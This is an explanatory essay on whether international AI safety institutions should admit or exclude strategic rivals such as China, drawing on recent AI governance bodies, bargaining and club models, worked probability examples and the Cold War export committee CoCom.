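# Inclusive versus exclusionary membership in international AI safety institutions

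## What does it mean to admit or exclude a rival, and what do today's AI bodies do?

International AI safety institutions are bodies through which governments work together on the risks of advanced AI. They range from treaty organisations with a headquarters to loose networks of government testing teams and summits with rotating hosts. All of them need a rule, written or not, about who may join. The rule becomes contentious when the candidate is a strategic rival, a state that competes with the body's leading members for military or technological advantage. Membership is inclusive if the rules let rivals join as full members, and exclusionary if the rules keep them out. Most of the argument is about whether bodies led by the United States and its allies should admit China. Since July 2026, when China and 28 other states founded an AI organisation in Shanghai, the same question also arises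 about admitting the United States and its allies to that organisation.

### Bletchley and San Francisco

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and invited China. According to Singer, Elmgren and Guest, in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), the decision was strategic, as the organisers had chosen to focus on major risks from the most capable models and judged China's presence critical. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak publicly defended the invitation, arguing that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power. Elmgren and Guest write in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* (November 2024) that the invitation met fierce opposition, reportedly including from some American officials.

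On the first day of the summit, China signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and 25 other countries. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led its delegation of academics. But the invitation had limits, and on the second day Sunak convened a smaller group of governments and companies to discuss testing new models. China was not among the governments that backed the resulting statement. The declaration's signatories had acknowledged that frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, could cause catastrophic harm, and had resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) cites this phrase, which is relevant because the network that followed did not include China.

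That network grew out of AI safety institutes, technical government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities and develop methods for doing so. The British and American governments each announced one at Bletchley, and other governments followed. In May 2024, at the second summit, in Seoul, a group of states declared that they wanted to link these institutes; China attended but did not sign. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department convened the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) in San Francisco. It had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

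Why China was missing remains unclear, and the explanations are mostly guesses. DigiChina collected several from observers who spoke privately. Chinese ministries may have failed to agree on an institute in time, the organisers may have wanted only "like-minded" partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited. Elmgren and Guest add that Beijing and Shanghai had each set up a local institute and were competing for the national role, and that copying an Anglo-American model fit poorly with China's own ambition to lead. These explanations can all be true. A government that expects rejection has less reason to build the institute that might qualify it for entry, and the lack of one then gives the organisers a reason to leave it out.

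China's lack of an institute does not adequately explain why it had no seat, since Kenya and Australia also had no institute at the time and both received invitations. Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement either, while Germany and Italy had signed it but took part only through the EU delegation. The membership list therefore did not come from a formal test that every member had passed. Elmgren and Guest report that the organisers did not invite China, although Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had said in September 2024 that officials were still working out which scientists might come. Individual Chinese experts joined some of the San Francisco meetings, though China was not a member.

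China launched a counterpart to the institutes in February 2025, but the Network's list of members has not changed since. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of a meeting in Seoul by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the same ten members. The absence of a Chinese institute was therefore probably not the only obstacle to China's membership. However, the Network has admitted nobody else in that time, so the unchanged list is weak evidence that it decided against China in particular.

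The Network did change its name. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, as the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) announced. The new name drops "safety" and fits the Network's current work on evaluation methods. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, also wrote that the American institute would continue to advocate for US interests in the Network's discussions.

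### Denying a rival and restraining it

Whether a rival belongs in a body depends first on what the body is for. Two purposes pull in opposite directions.

A denial regime is an arrangement whose members jointly withhold a technology from states outside it. Suppose the states that make advanced AI chips agree not to sell them to a particular country. If that country joined, it would have a say in what the others withheld from it. It would also see the list of controlled goods and some of the intelligence behind the list, and so learn which of its purchases the members had noticed. A denial regime therefore cannot sensibly admit a country while that country remains its target, even if there is goodwill on both sides.

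The members do need every other important supplier to take part. Otherwise, a supplier outside the agreement can backfill, meaning it sells or builds what the members refuse to. The members also have to police themselves to prevent leakage, in which controlled goods or knowledge reach the target through their own firms, officials or territory. Either problem can make a denial regime fail even while its target remains outside.

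In a mutual restraint agreement, each member limits its own conduct on condition that the others do too. Suppose two rival states can each train a type of model that both consider dangerous, and one agrees with its allies not to train it while the other promises nothing. The first state and its allies bear the whole burden of restraint but remove only their own share of the danger, and the other state may overtake them in the meantime. The agreement doesn't secure the rival's restraint, which is what the first state hoped to get in return for its own.

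A rival that agrees to restraint may not comply, so an agreement with a state that nobody trusts needs verification by methods that do not rely on trust. The rival's agreement also does not always require a seat in the same body, since two states can restrain themselves through a bilateral pact or matching public declarations. Mutual restraint is therefore a strong reason to seek the rival's participation, but a weaker reason to admit it to any given institution.

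Governments produced an example of each kind in November 2026. In the middle of the month, ten of them signed the San Francisco Declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). They aim to combat unauthorised transfer and misuse of technology, and Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) links the declaration to competition with China. This is an early, loose denial arrangement with five working groups. It imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). Even so, it would make little sense to give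 China a seat in a working group meant to keep technology from leaking to China.

A few days later, President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) is based on Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remarks about the agreement after the trip. China's participation was essential because the same pledge with only Tokyo and London would have placed no limit on Chinese forces. The United States took part in both arrangements within about a week, which is consistent because a state can withhold chips from a rival and still want the rival's promise about the use of weapons.

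Much of the work of AI safety bodies is exchanging information, such as test methods, findings about models and warnings of incidents, rather than denial or restraint. The Network does little else. A rival's membership can make sense for this purpose, but it isn't essential, since ten governments can usefully compare their evaluation methods without an eleventh. If China joined, the other members would learn what Chinese laboratories know, and China would learn some of what the others know. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on the information. Sharing methods for scoring a benchmark is less dangerous than sharing test questions about building a biological weapon.

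The label "AI safety institution" covers all of these, and governments sometimes combine them in a single document. On 9 November 2026, nine states and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The signatories agreed to exchange information by publishing the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and improving the reporting of serious incidents. The developers among them also agreed to a form of restraint, committing to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

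The US, Chinese and Russian governments did not sign the Paris Declaration. Several American companies did, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer did. The Chinese absence leaves less data for the exchange of test results. It is more awkward for the shutdown commitment, because American and European developers have accepted a duty that their Chinese competitors have not. That matters little if the duty is easy to meet or if a company would want a shutdown mechanism anyway. A one-sided commitment to a more burdensome limit, such as a pause in training, would be hard to sustain.

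Disputes about membership often go wrong because the two sides picture different institutions, and each may be right about its own. People who think of an AI body as a way to protect a technological lead will find admitting China self-defeating, while people who think of it as a pact against reckless development will say the same of excluding China.

A denial regime need not target the rival. Two competing powers may both want to keep a technology from third parties, and then each needs the other inside as a fellow supplier. A proposal that China's new institute circulated at its launch in 2025, which Singer and colleagues reproduce, is partly of this kind. It calls for international cooperation against the use of AI by terrorist groups and organised crime, and for the means to curb the spread of dangerous models. Export control regimes have both excluded and admitted rivals. CoCom, the Western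 committee of the Cold War, excluded the states it targeted. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had the Soviet Union as a founder, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom, admitted Russia.

### What a seat consists of

"In" and "out" are rough terms, because a state can relate to a body in several ways. A full member takes part in decisions, receives what the members share and accepts their obligations. An observer attends some or all meetings but takes no part in decisions and often can't see confidential material. An adherent follows the rules without having a seat.

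AI governance has rough equivalents of the two lesser positions, observer status and adherence. The Chinese scientists in San Francisco were something like observers, except that they came as individuals and could not speak for their government. The equivalent of adherence is the pledge developers made at the Seoul summit to write safety frameworks with concrete risk thresholds that would trigger protective action. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed at the time, and two more, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed later. Singer and colleagues also describe a domestic Chinese version, drawn up by an industry alliance under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Seventeen companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, so far more Chinese developers were willing to accept a national text than an international one. The arrangement spreads similar norms with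 little political difficulty, but it gives foreign governments no standing to complain if a company ignores them.

How much a rival gains from a seat, and how much the other members may risk by granting it, depends largely on how the body makes decisions. Under a consensus rule, any member can block a decision, so admitting a rival gives it a veto over new rules and usually over new members. The others cannot easily take that veto back if relations worsen. Under majority voting, admitting a rival is less risky for existing members, but the rival may hesitate to join a body in which the others can outvote it.

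National discretion, the rule that each member decides for itself how to apply what the group has agreed, also limits what is at stake in admitting a rival. The Paris Declaration allows such discretion. Developers must meet safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so French and Japanese regulators may settle on different ones. Discretion makes it easier to bring rivals together because joining commits them to less, but it also lets a state join without changing anything at home. A body that combines consensus with wide discretion can therefore admit almost any state, but its members should not expect admission to change much.

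### Why China is the main case

A restraint agreement needs to include the states that could do what it restricts, and few states can develop frontier AI. Singer and colleagues take the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 as confirmation that Chinese frontier developers had become globally competitive. As of December 2026, the strongest public models still come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models trail them by some months. Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. The leading laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so comparing public releases may understate the gap.

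A lead of some months over Chinese developers supports both sides of the membership dispute. One argument for admitting China is that a limit observed only by American and allied developers might delay a dangerous capability by well under a year before a Chinese company reached it. Those who favor exclusion can reply that a narrow lead should be guarded closely, above all if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. The disagreement depends partly on whether the leading states could use a lead of that size for anything, such as additional safety work, before it ran out.

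Open weights complicate both arguments. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, no entry rule or later agreement can recall them, and copies will circulate among members and non-members. A denial regime aimed at China does nothing about a model that China releases openly. A restraint agreement would have to cover the decision to publish, which a Chinese company or regulator makes.

Russia is also a strategic rival of the United States and its allies, but it has no developer near the frontier. Its membership matters more for military uses, leakage and how a body that decides by consensus would function than for whether a limit on frontier training would work.

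The United States' willingness to restrain itself on AI is in doubt, as is China's. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump argued against regulation because it might slow innovation, while Xi wanted humans to keep control of AI. Speeches are weak evidence of what a government will do, and Singer and colleagues found in 2025 that Chinese leaders' immediate priority was innovation and growth. Still, inviting a rival to agree to mutual restraint makes sense only if the inviting state is ready to restrain itself.

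### Who belongs to what

The table shows where the three powers stood in December 2026. It includes the two declarations of November 2026 for comparison, although neither created an organisation.

| Body | Entry rule | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network (2024) | In practice by invitation; the same ten members since its founding | Yes | No | No |
| AI summit series (from 2023) | The host government chooses whom to invite | Yes | Yes, from the first summit | Not at Bletchley |
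| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly appoints experts in a personal capacity | No state seats | No state seats | No state seats |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to every UN member state | Entitled to attend | Entitled to attend | Entitled to attend |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, WAICO (2026) | Founding members are the 29 states that signed the agreement in Shanghai | No | Yes | Yes |
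| US-China dialogue (2026) | The two governments only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pax Silica San Francisco Declaration (2026) | Signature by partner states | Yes | No | No |
| Paris Declaration (2026) | Signature by states and companies | No, though US companies signed | No | No |

Two of these bodies are very recent. China, Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and 23 other states signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, as Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported. In September, Trump and Xi agreed on the bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese account, and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) gives the American one.

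The United States and China appear together in three kinds of setting: summits, which require little of attendees; the United Nations, where both are already members; and a bilateral dialogue. The Network and WAICO, the two bodies with their own standing membership, each include only one of the two countries. None of the bodies in the table brings both governments into a multilateral organisation with binding limits on frontier AI, so there is no direct record of how such an organisation would fare. The best evidence comes from other technologies.

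Members of a body can still deal bilaterally with a rival it excludes. Britain's institute met its Beijing counterpart in October 2024, a month before the San Francisco meeting. Singapore, a founding member of the Network, has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. What members learn from Chinese institutions in this way does not automatically reach the rest.

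### CnAISDA, the Chinese counterpart

If the Network admitted China, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) would presumably represent it. CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit, where its backers presented it as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. Its Chinese name is closer to "development and safety research network", which puts development first. Singer and colleagues suggest that the order may have been changed deliberately, to emphasize safety to foreign audiences and development at home.

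CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions. DigiChina lists eight: Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two research bodies connected with the industry ministry. Tsinghua is the hub and supplies the association's address and telephone number. The structure spared the government from choosing among rival institutes in Beijing and Shanghai. Canada, France and India have also spread the work of their institutes across several organisations.

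The association's main function is to represent China abroad, and it has people who can do that. Fu Ying, who announced its creation, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, has warned Chinese audiences that AI could eliminate humanity. Xue Lan advises China's cabinet, the State Council. The association also gives foreign institutes a recognised counterpart. Elmgren and Guest explain that these institutes previously had to guess which Chinese organisation was influential on a given subject, and risked spending their effort on one that was not.

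CnAISDA had little domestic capacity when Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025. They found no sign of dedicated staff, research teams or a budget, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA did not test models itself, but some of its constituent institutions did. Their tests ranged from checking for content that the Chinese government dislikes to checking whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. The quality of this work was sometimes hard to judge from outside. The association's tie to the state was also unclear. Fu Ying wrote that it had government support but did not name the department that gave it.

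A coalition of Chinese research institutes can compare evaluation methods with foreign colleagues and share their ideas at home. It cannot promise that DeepSeek or Alibaba will refrain from training a particular model, or give inspectors access to their data centres. For that, other governments would need a commitment from the Chinese state. The same is true to some degree of the Western institutes, which are technical bodies and do not make treaties. A Chinese seat in the Network would therefore be for exchanging information.

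The US already restricts exports to one organisation in CnAISDA, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the Commerce Department has placed on its Entity List. The China Center for Information Industry Development, a research body of the industry ministry, also does work for the military industry. An American official who wanted technical cooperation with CnAISDA would have to find a way around both obstacles or work only with partners that have no such ties.

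Both inviting China and excluding it may have contributed to the creation of CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues trace the association back to Bletchley, where Chinese scientists and officials saw the first institutes announced and some began to want one. If so, the British invitation helped build support for AI safety inside China. But the association appeared three months after the Network met without China, and DigiChina presents it as a bid to be included, so exclusion may also have been part of the motive. Singer and colleagues think Chinese leaders backed the project largely because they wanted a role in global AI governance. If that is right, China values membership and other governments could use it in bargaining, but it is less certain that a Chinese delegation would have the authority to change how models are built in China.

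## When does adding members weaken an agreement?

Adding members weakens some kinds of agreement but not others. The breadth of an agreement is the number of states in it, and its depth is how far it makes them change what they would otherwise do. If forty states agree only to continue their existing policies, the agreement is broad but shallow. Many diplomats and scholars assume that greater breadth means less depth, because each reluctant state that joins lowers what the group can require of every member. On that view, a government that wants strict limits on AI should start with willing partners and leave a rival like China until later, if it invites China at all.

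### Breadth against depth

In 1998, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the best-known argument for starting small. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains it with eleven states that must choose a single limit on pollution in a shared body of water. The states are numbered in order from 1, which wants the strictest limit, to 11, which wants the loosest. If they decide by simple majority, they adopt the middle state's preferred limit, because a majority prefers it to anything stricter or looser. All eleven states would therefore adopt the limit state 6 wants, while states 1 to 5 alone would adopt the stricter limit state 3 wants.

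This doesn't settle which group is better for the water, since the six states left out keep polluting as before. Downs and his colleagues expected a body to become deeper over time if it began with its most committed members and admitted others as they became willing to accept a strict standard.

The order of entry can matter even if the newcomers never become more willing. Suppose that states 1 to 5 settle on state 3's limit, and that changing it later takes two-thirds of the members. They can then admit states 6, 7 and 8 without losing the limit, because five of the eight members would like to loosen it but they need six votes. If the same eight states had negotiated together from the start, the middle of the group would have been between states 4 and 5, and the limit would have been looser. If state 9 also joins, the members who want a looser limit have the six votes they need.

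A consensus rule protects the founders' limit even more, because any founder can block a change that loosens it. But it also lets any new member block a change that tightens it. This is a serious drawback for AI rules, which may need revision with each new generation of models.

Gilligan replies to Downs and his colleagues that the trade-off comes from assuming that all members must accept the same limit. If states 1 and 2 want clean water and state 3 does not, letting states 1 and 2 pollute more does not make the treaty more attractive to state 3. State 3 wants permission to pollute, so the treaty can give it a loose limit, still below its present level of pollution, and keep strict limits for the others.

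He tests this with a bargaining model. Each state i chooses its own pollution xᵢ, would ideally set it at zᵢ, and wants everyone else's to be zero. Its welfare is −(xᵢ − zᵢ)² minus the sum of the squares of the other states' pollution. A randomly chosen state proposes a treaty that names the states to invite and sets a separate limit for each. If any invited state refuses, the bargaining goes to another round. Once all have accepted, they punish cheating by returning to their uncontrolled levels for a fixed number of rounds. The proposer must therefore offer each state enough to make signing better than waiting and complying better than cheating. In equilibrium, the proposer invites every state.

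In Gilligan's numerical example, four states would each choose a pollution level of 1 and a fifth, more reluctant state would choose 2.

| | No treaty | Treaty without state 5 | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 (the proposer) | 1 | 0.465 | 0.514 |
| States 2, 3 and 4, each | 1 | 0.333 | 0.11 |
| State 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.465 | 2.182 |

When the reluctant state, state 5, is admitted, states 2, 3 and 4 accept tighter limits because they now get something in return, while the proposer slightly relaxes its own. Total pollution falls by 64 percent with all five states in the treaty, compared with 42 percent without state 5.

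The model leaves out free-riding and competition for relative advantage, which both matter a great deal between rivals. State 5 would be better off outside the treaty, benefiting from the others' restraint, and it signs only because its refusal would keep the treaty from taking effect for anyone. Gilligan acknowledges this as a limitation, since real treaties usually take effect without every relevant state. The states in his model also gain nothing from polluting more than their neighbours. But rivals in AI care about who is ahead, so a country with a strict limit may object to a looser one for its competitor even if the total danger falls.

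The historical examples fit his distinction fairly well. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals let its members' levels differ, and it took effect with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 percent of world consumption of the main chemicals. The founders of the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, invited many states and admitted highly protectionist ones such as India. By contrast, a currency union has one money supply for all members, and European governments argued over whether a committed core should go first.

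An AI agreement could set different limits on training compute for different states, but a flat ban on some capability would have to apply equally to all of them. Adding a rival doesn't weaken even a flat ban if the rival wants it as much as the other members do. Adding a rival weakens an agreement most when the rule must be the same for everyone and the rival wants a weaker one.

The tradeoff between breadth and depth can also appear after an agreement is founded. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), distinguishes how deep an agreement is at its founding from how well it promotes cooperation as members join. A body might start out broad and deep and still become less effective as it grows, particularly if it decides by consensus.

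### Cheating, trust and the division of gains

*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) argues that states deliberately design institutions to suit the problems they face. It calls its predictions conjectures because they are not formally derived, and three of them concern membership.

Membership is likely to be narrower where states have strong incentives to cheat. Large groups find it harder to get everyone to contribute, while a small club can limit its benefits to members that do. If two states can punish a third only by suspending the agreement, they also interrupt their own cooperation each time they punish a violation. An unreliable rival could therefore damage an agreement that worked well without it.

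They also expected narrower membership where states are unsure of each other's intentions. A demanding entry requirement helps to sort applicants, because a state that means to comply will meet it and a state that plans to cheat may not. The WTO, for instance, makes applicants bring important domestic rules into line before they join, and NATO demands political and military reforms. This is a reason to set conditions for China's entry rather than bar it permanently, since a state that can never get in has no way to show what it intends.

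Koremenos and colleagues' third conjecture is that states will bring in more members when they disagree mainly about how to divide the gains. Two rivals on their own tend to see each other's gains as losses. That comparison matters less when more states are present, and a state that does badly out of one partner can make up for it with another.

An agreement to restrain AI would probably face all of these problems together. Koremenos and colleagues accept that problems of cheating and distribution require opposite membership rules when they occur together. They suggest addressing one of them by other means, such as widening the range of issues the agreement covers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did something similar by offering peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

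In *Rational Design*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) compared the conjectures with eight case studies, ranging from NATO's enlargement to treaties on prisoners of war. The cases on uncertainty and distribution supported the conjectures about them. But all three cases on cheating went against the expectation that it would lead to narrow membership, two of them with qualifications.

Koremenos and colleagues offer two explanations. States rarely expel a member, so the threat of expulsion does little to discipline anyone. Second, when one state causes a harm that others suffer, leaving it out defeats the purpose of the agreement. If German factories pollute a river that flows into the Netherlands, an agreement without Germany does nothing for the Dutch. A rival that can build dangerous AI is in much the same position as the polluter. Three cases are thin evidence, but they are reason to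 doubt that a temptation to cheat justifies exclusion by itself.

Exclusion can also affect relations with the states outside. In his NATO case study, Andrew Kydd found that enlargement built trust among the entrants but weakened it between NATO and Russia. Strict entry criteria somewhat reduced the loss of trust with Russia, because they showed that the alliance was not admitting every state that asked.

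### A worked example: consensus

Under some decision rules, adding members can make decisions harder to reach even if nobody cheats. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a body decides by consensus and that each member independently accepts a given proposal with probability 0.95. With 17 members, the proposal passes with probability 0.95¹⁷, or about 42 percent. With 42 members, it passes about 12 percent of the time. Adding a single rival that accepts with probability 0.3 to the original 17 lowers the chance of passing to about 13 percent, roughly the same effect as adding 23 members that each accept with probability 0.95.

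Assuming that members vote independently probably overstates how often friendly members block a proposal, because allies often share reasons for supporting or opposing a measure. If the friendly members always voted alike, a proposal would pass 95 percent of the time, whether there were 17 of them or 42. Adding the rival, still voting independently, would cut that to 28.5 percent. The more often friendly members vote alike, the more of the difficulty in passing a proposal comes from the rival.

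The rival's average may also combine very different responses to different kinds of proposal. Suppose it accepts every routine proposal, which make up 30 percent of the agenda, and blocks everything else. Routine proposals then pass 42 percent of the time, just as before, and the rest never pass. The body could still update technical lists but could not act on anything the rival cared about. In practice, members would also rewrite proposals to win the rival over. More would pass, but admitting the rival would have weakened the texts.

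In theory, voting removes most of the problem. If 12 of the 18 members could pass a proposal, the 17 friendly members would almost always succeed. Koremenos and colleagues expect states to give up vetoes as a body grows, as happened when the European Union moved towards qualified majorities. But they also expect states to insist on vetoes when they cannot foresee how an institution's rules will affect them. Governments know little about what AI will be able to do in five years, so major powers might be reluctant to join a large AI body without vetoes, even though vetoes could make it hard for that body to function.

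### Making it costly to stay out

Economists call a voluntary group a club if its members share the cost of something and can exclude outsiders from the benefits, or penalise them, without much loss to themselves. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) applies the idea to free-riding, in which a state benefits from other states' efforts without contributing.

In his simplest model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output times the worldwide damage from a ton of emissions, because it ignores the harm to everyone else. Ten equal countries would therefore cut emissions by only a tenth of the efficient amount. With countries of their actual sizes, the figure is about 12 percent.

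Voluntary agreements without penalties barely improve on having no agreement. Each country that joins raises the carbon price that is best for the group, which increases what any one member saves by leaving. If countries are identical, only coalitions of two or three are stable. Ten such countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level.

Nordhaus proposes that members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from nonmembers. In his calculations, a fairly low tariff brings in many countries if the target price is no more than about $50 per ton of carbon dioxide.

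An international club can use penalties to recruit outsiders if any country that meets its obligations can join. Penalties give a rival no reason to meet those obligations if the club would bar it anyway. The penalties must also do little harm to the members imposing them, but a rival large enough to be worth restraining can usually retaliate. An AI club would need to withhold some benefit besides safety, because outsiders benefit from an avoided disaster as much as members do.

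The finding about small coalitions is less discouraging for frontier AI than for the climate. By Nordhaus's formula, two equal countries would go halfway to the efficient level even without an agreement, and a pair is a stable coalition. He suggests that the 2014 climate agreement between China and the United States might be an example of such a pair. Since few states can build the most capable models, a small agreement could cover most of the danger if it included the rivals among those states. The arguments for a small membership therefore don't always support limiting it to friendly states.

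### Choosing members by alignment

States often choose partners for reasons that have little to do with the task. Davis and Pratt (2020), in *The forces of attraction*, studied membership in 231 economic organisations from 1949 to 2014. They left out universal bodies with open membership, where existing members don't choose who joins. They measured geopolitical alignment by alliances and similarity of voting at the United Nations, and used trade between states as a proxy for economic reasons to cooperate. Both predicted who joined. They estimated that geopolitical alignment accounted for 44 percent of membership decisions, and found that it mattered both when states founded organisations and when they enlarged them.

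Davis's *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023) extended the work to the membership rules of more than three hundred organisations. In a later summary, *Who Joins the Club?* (2025), Davis writes that founders often leave entry rules vague on purpose so that they can admit allies quickly and set harder terms for rivals. For example, the United States urged other GATT members to admit Japan without making it remove substantial trade barriers.

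One reason for such favouritism is that economic gains can increase military strength. Another is that members can use the offer of entry as leverage. China was close to joining the GATT in 1989 when the Tiananmen massacre led members to suspend the talks. Davis and Pratt note that this leverage shrinks greatly once a state has joined, and Davis adds that exit and expulsion are rare. A government should therefore treat the admission of a rival as close to permanent and settle the conditions beforehand.

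Admitting friendly states can also weaken an agreement. Stone (2023) draws attention to the argument in Christina L. Davis's *Discriminatory Clubs* that clubs can overexpand when vague rules let in states that comply poorly and then stay. The WTO had grown to 164 members by 2023, and trade bargaining moved to smaller agreements after its Doha round of negotiations became deadlocked. An AI body that admitted many allies for diplomatic reasons could become just as unwieldy, even if it had no rivals as members.

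Stone also notes that countries that are allies or vote together may share an ideology or culture, so security may not explain the pattern. He adds that most organisations have no record of who applied, so a rival may be absent because the members refused it or because it never asked to join. It is also unclear which of these explains China's absence from the Network.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, sorted fifteen AI governance bodies and texts by their entry rules, shortly before WAICO's founding. They classed the Network as open to states with shared values, although its invitations followed no published test. They classed WAICO's proposed design as open to any sovereign state. Davis's results suggest that formally open membership may not make much difference to which states join, since states also join organisations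 alongside their friends.

### A worked example: two blocs

A mutual restraint agreement has a further difficulty, because a disaster in one place may harm everyone. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that two blocs each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing an AI disaster. With no agreement, the chance of at least one disaster is 19 percent. A strict agreement within one bloc that cuts its chance to 2 percent lowers the total to 1 − (0.98 × 0.90), or 11.8 percent. A loose agreement that covers both blocs and leaves each with a 5 percent chance lowers the total further, to 9.75 percent.

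The loose agreement does better even though it requires much less of the first bloc. It remains better as long as it lowers each bloc's chance below about 6.1 percent. Even a perfect agreement within one bloc would leave the other bloc's chance at 10 percent. However, the ranking depends on how the rival behaves under each agreement.

| Assumption | Strict agreement, one bloc | Loose agreement, both blocs |
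|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 11.8% | 9.75% |
| The outsider races, and its chance rises to 15% | 16.7% | 9.75% |
| The outsider copies the precautions, and its chance falls to 6% | 7.9% | 9.75% |
| The rival signs the loose agreement and ignores it | 11.8% | 14.5% |
| The rival's chance was only 4%, and the loose agreement halves it | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| The two blocs' disasters overlap as much as possible | 10% | 5% |

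Racing by the outsider strengthens the case for inclusion. If the first bloc's restraint led the outsider to hurry and raised its chance of disaster above about 17.3 percent, the strict agreement would be worse than no agreement. An outsider under less competitive pressure might instead slow down, or adopt the same precautions for its own safety. If its chance of disaster then fell below about 7.9 percent, the strict agreement would be the better choice.

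The possibility of cheating strengthens the case for exclusion. If the rival signs and changes nothing, the first bloc has accepted a weaker standard and received nothing in return. The loose agreement is still better if the probability of such cheating is below about 43 percent. That threshold is generous, but it depends on the agreement halving each bloc's risk when both comply. If the agreement only reduced each bloc's risk to 6 percent, the threshold would fall to about 4 percent.

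If a loose agreement halves the danger each bloc poses, it is worth having only when the rival's chance of causing a disaster without the agreement is above about 5.9 percent. A government that thinks the rival is too far behind to cause a disaster therefore has less reason to weaken its own rules to get an agreement.

The ranking in the basic case stays the same even if the disasters are not independent. If they overlap as much as possible, perhaps because both blocs use the same flawed method, the total is the larger of the two chances. If they can never both happen, the chances add up to 12 percent under the strict agreement and 10 percent under the loose one.

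The comparison so far assumes that the first bloc must choose between strict rules and the rival's participation. Gilligan's argument suggests that the first bloc could keep its strict rules while the rival accepts only the loose ones. The total chance of disaster would then be 6.9 percent. If the rival cheated, the chance would return to 11.8 percent, no worse than under the strict agreement alone, provided that membership had not helped the rival build more dangerous systems. The first bloc would have to tolerate a competitor working under looser limits, but it already does so when the rival is outside the agreement.

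## What did CoCom gain and lose by excluding the states it targeted?

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was the main denial regime of the Cold War. Between 1950 and 1994, the United States and its allies used it to agree on which goods and know-how to withhold from the Soviet Union and other communist states. Excluding those states let the members work in secret against a common target, and their controls probably delayed Soviet military technology by some years. But much technology reached the Soviet Union anyway, partly through the members' own companies, and attempts to enforce the controls caused conflict among the allies.

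### How the committee worked

CoCom had no founding treaty and rested on a "gentlemen's agreement". *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023) explains that the members largely hid its operations from the public so that governments could take part without facing criticism at home. By the end it had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

Delegates met in Paris and kept three lists: nuclear items, munitions and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. According to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989), the dual-use list covered goods used mainly to make weapons, goods containing unique know-how that would significantly help a weapons programme, and goods that the target states lacked and were unlikely to develop soon. The committee never published the lists, though members' export rules revealed much of their content.

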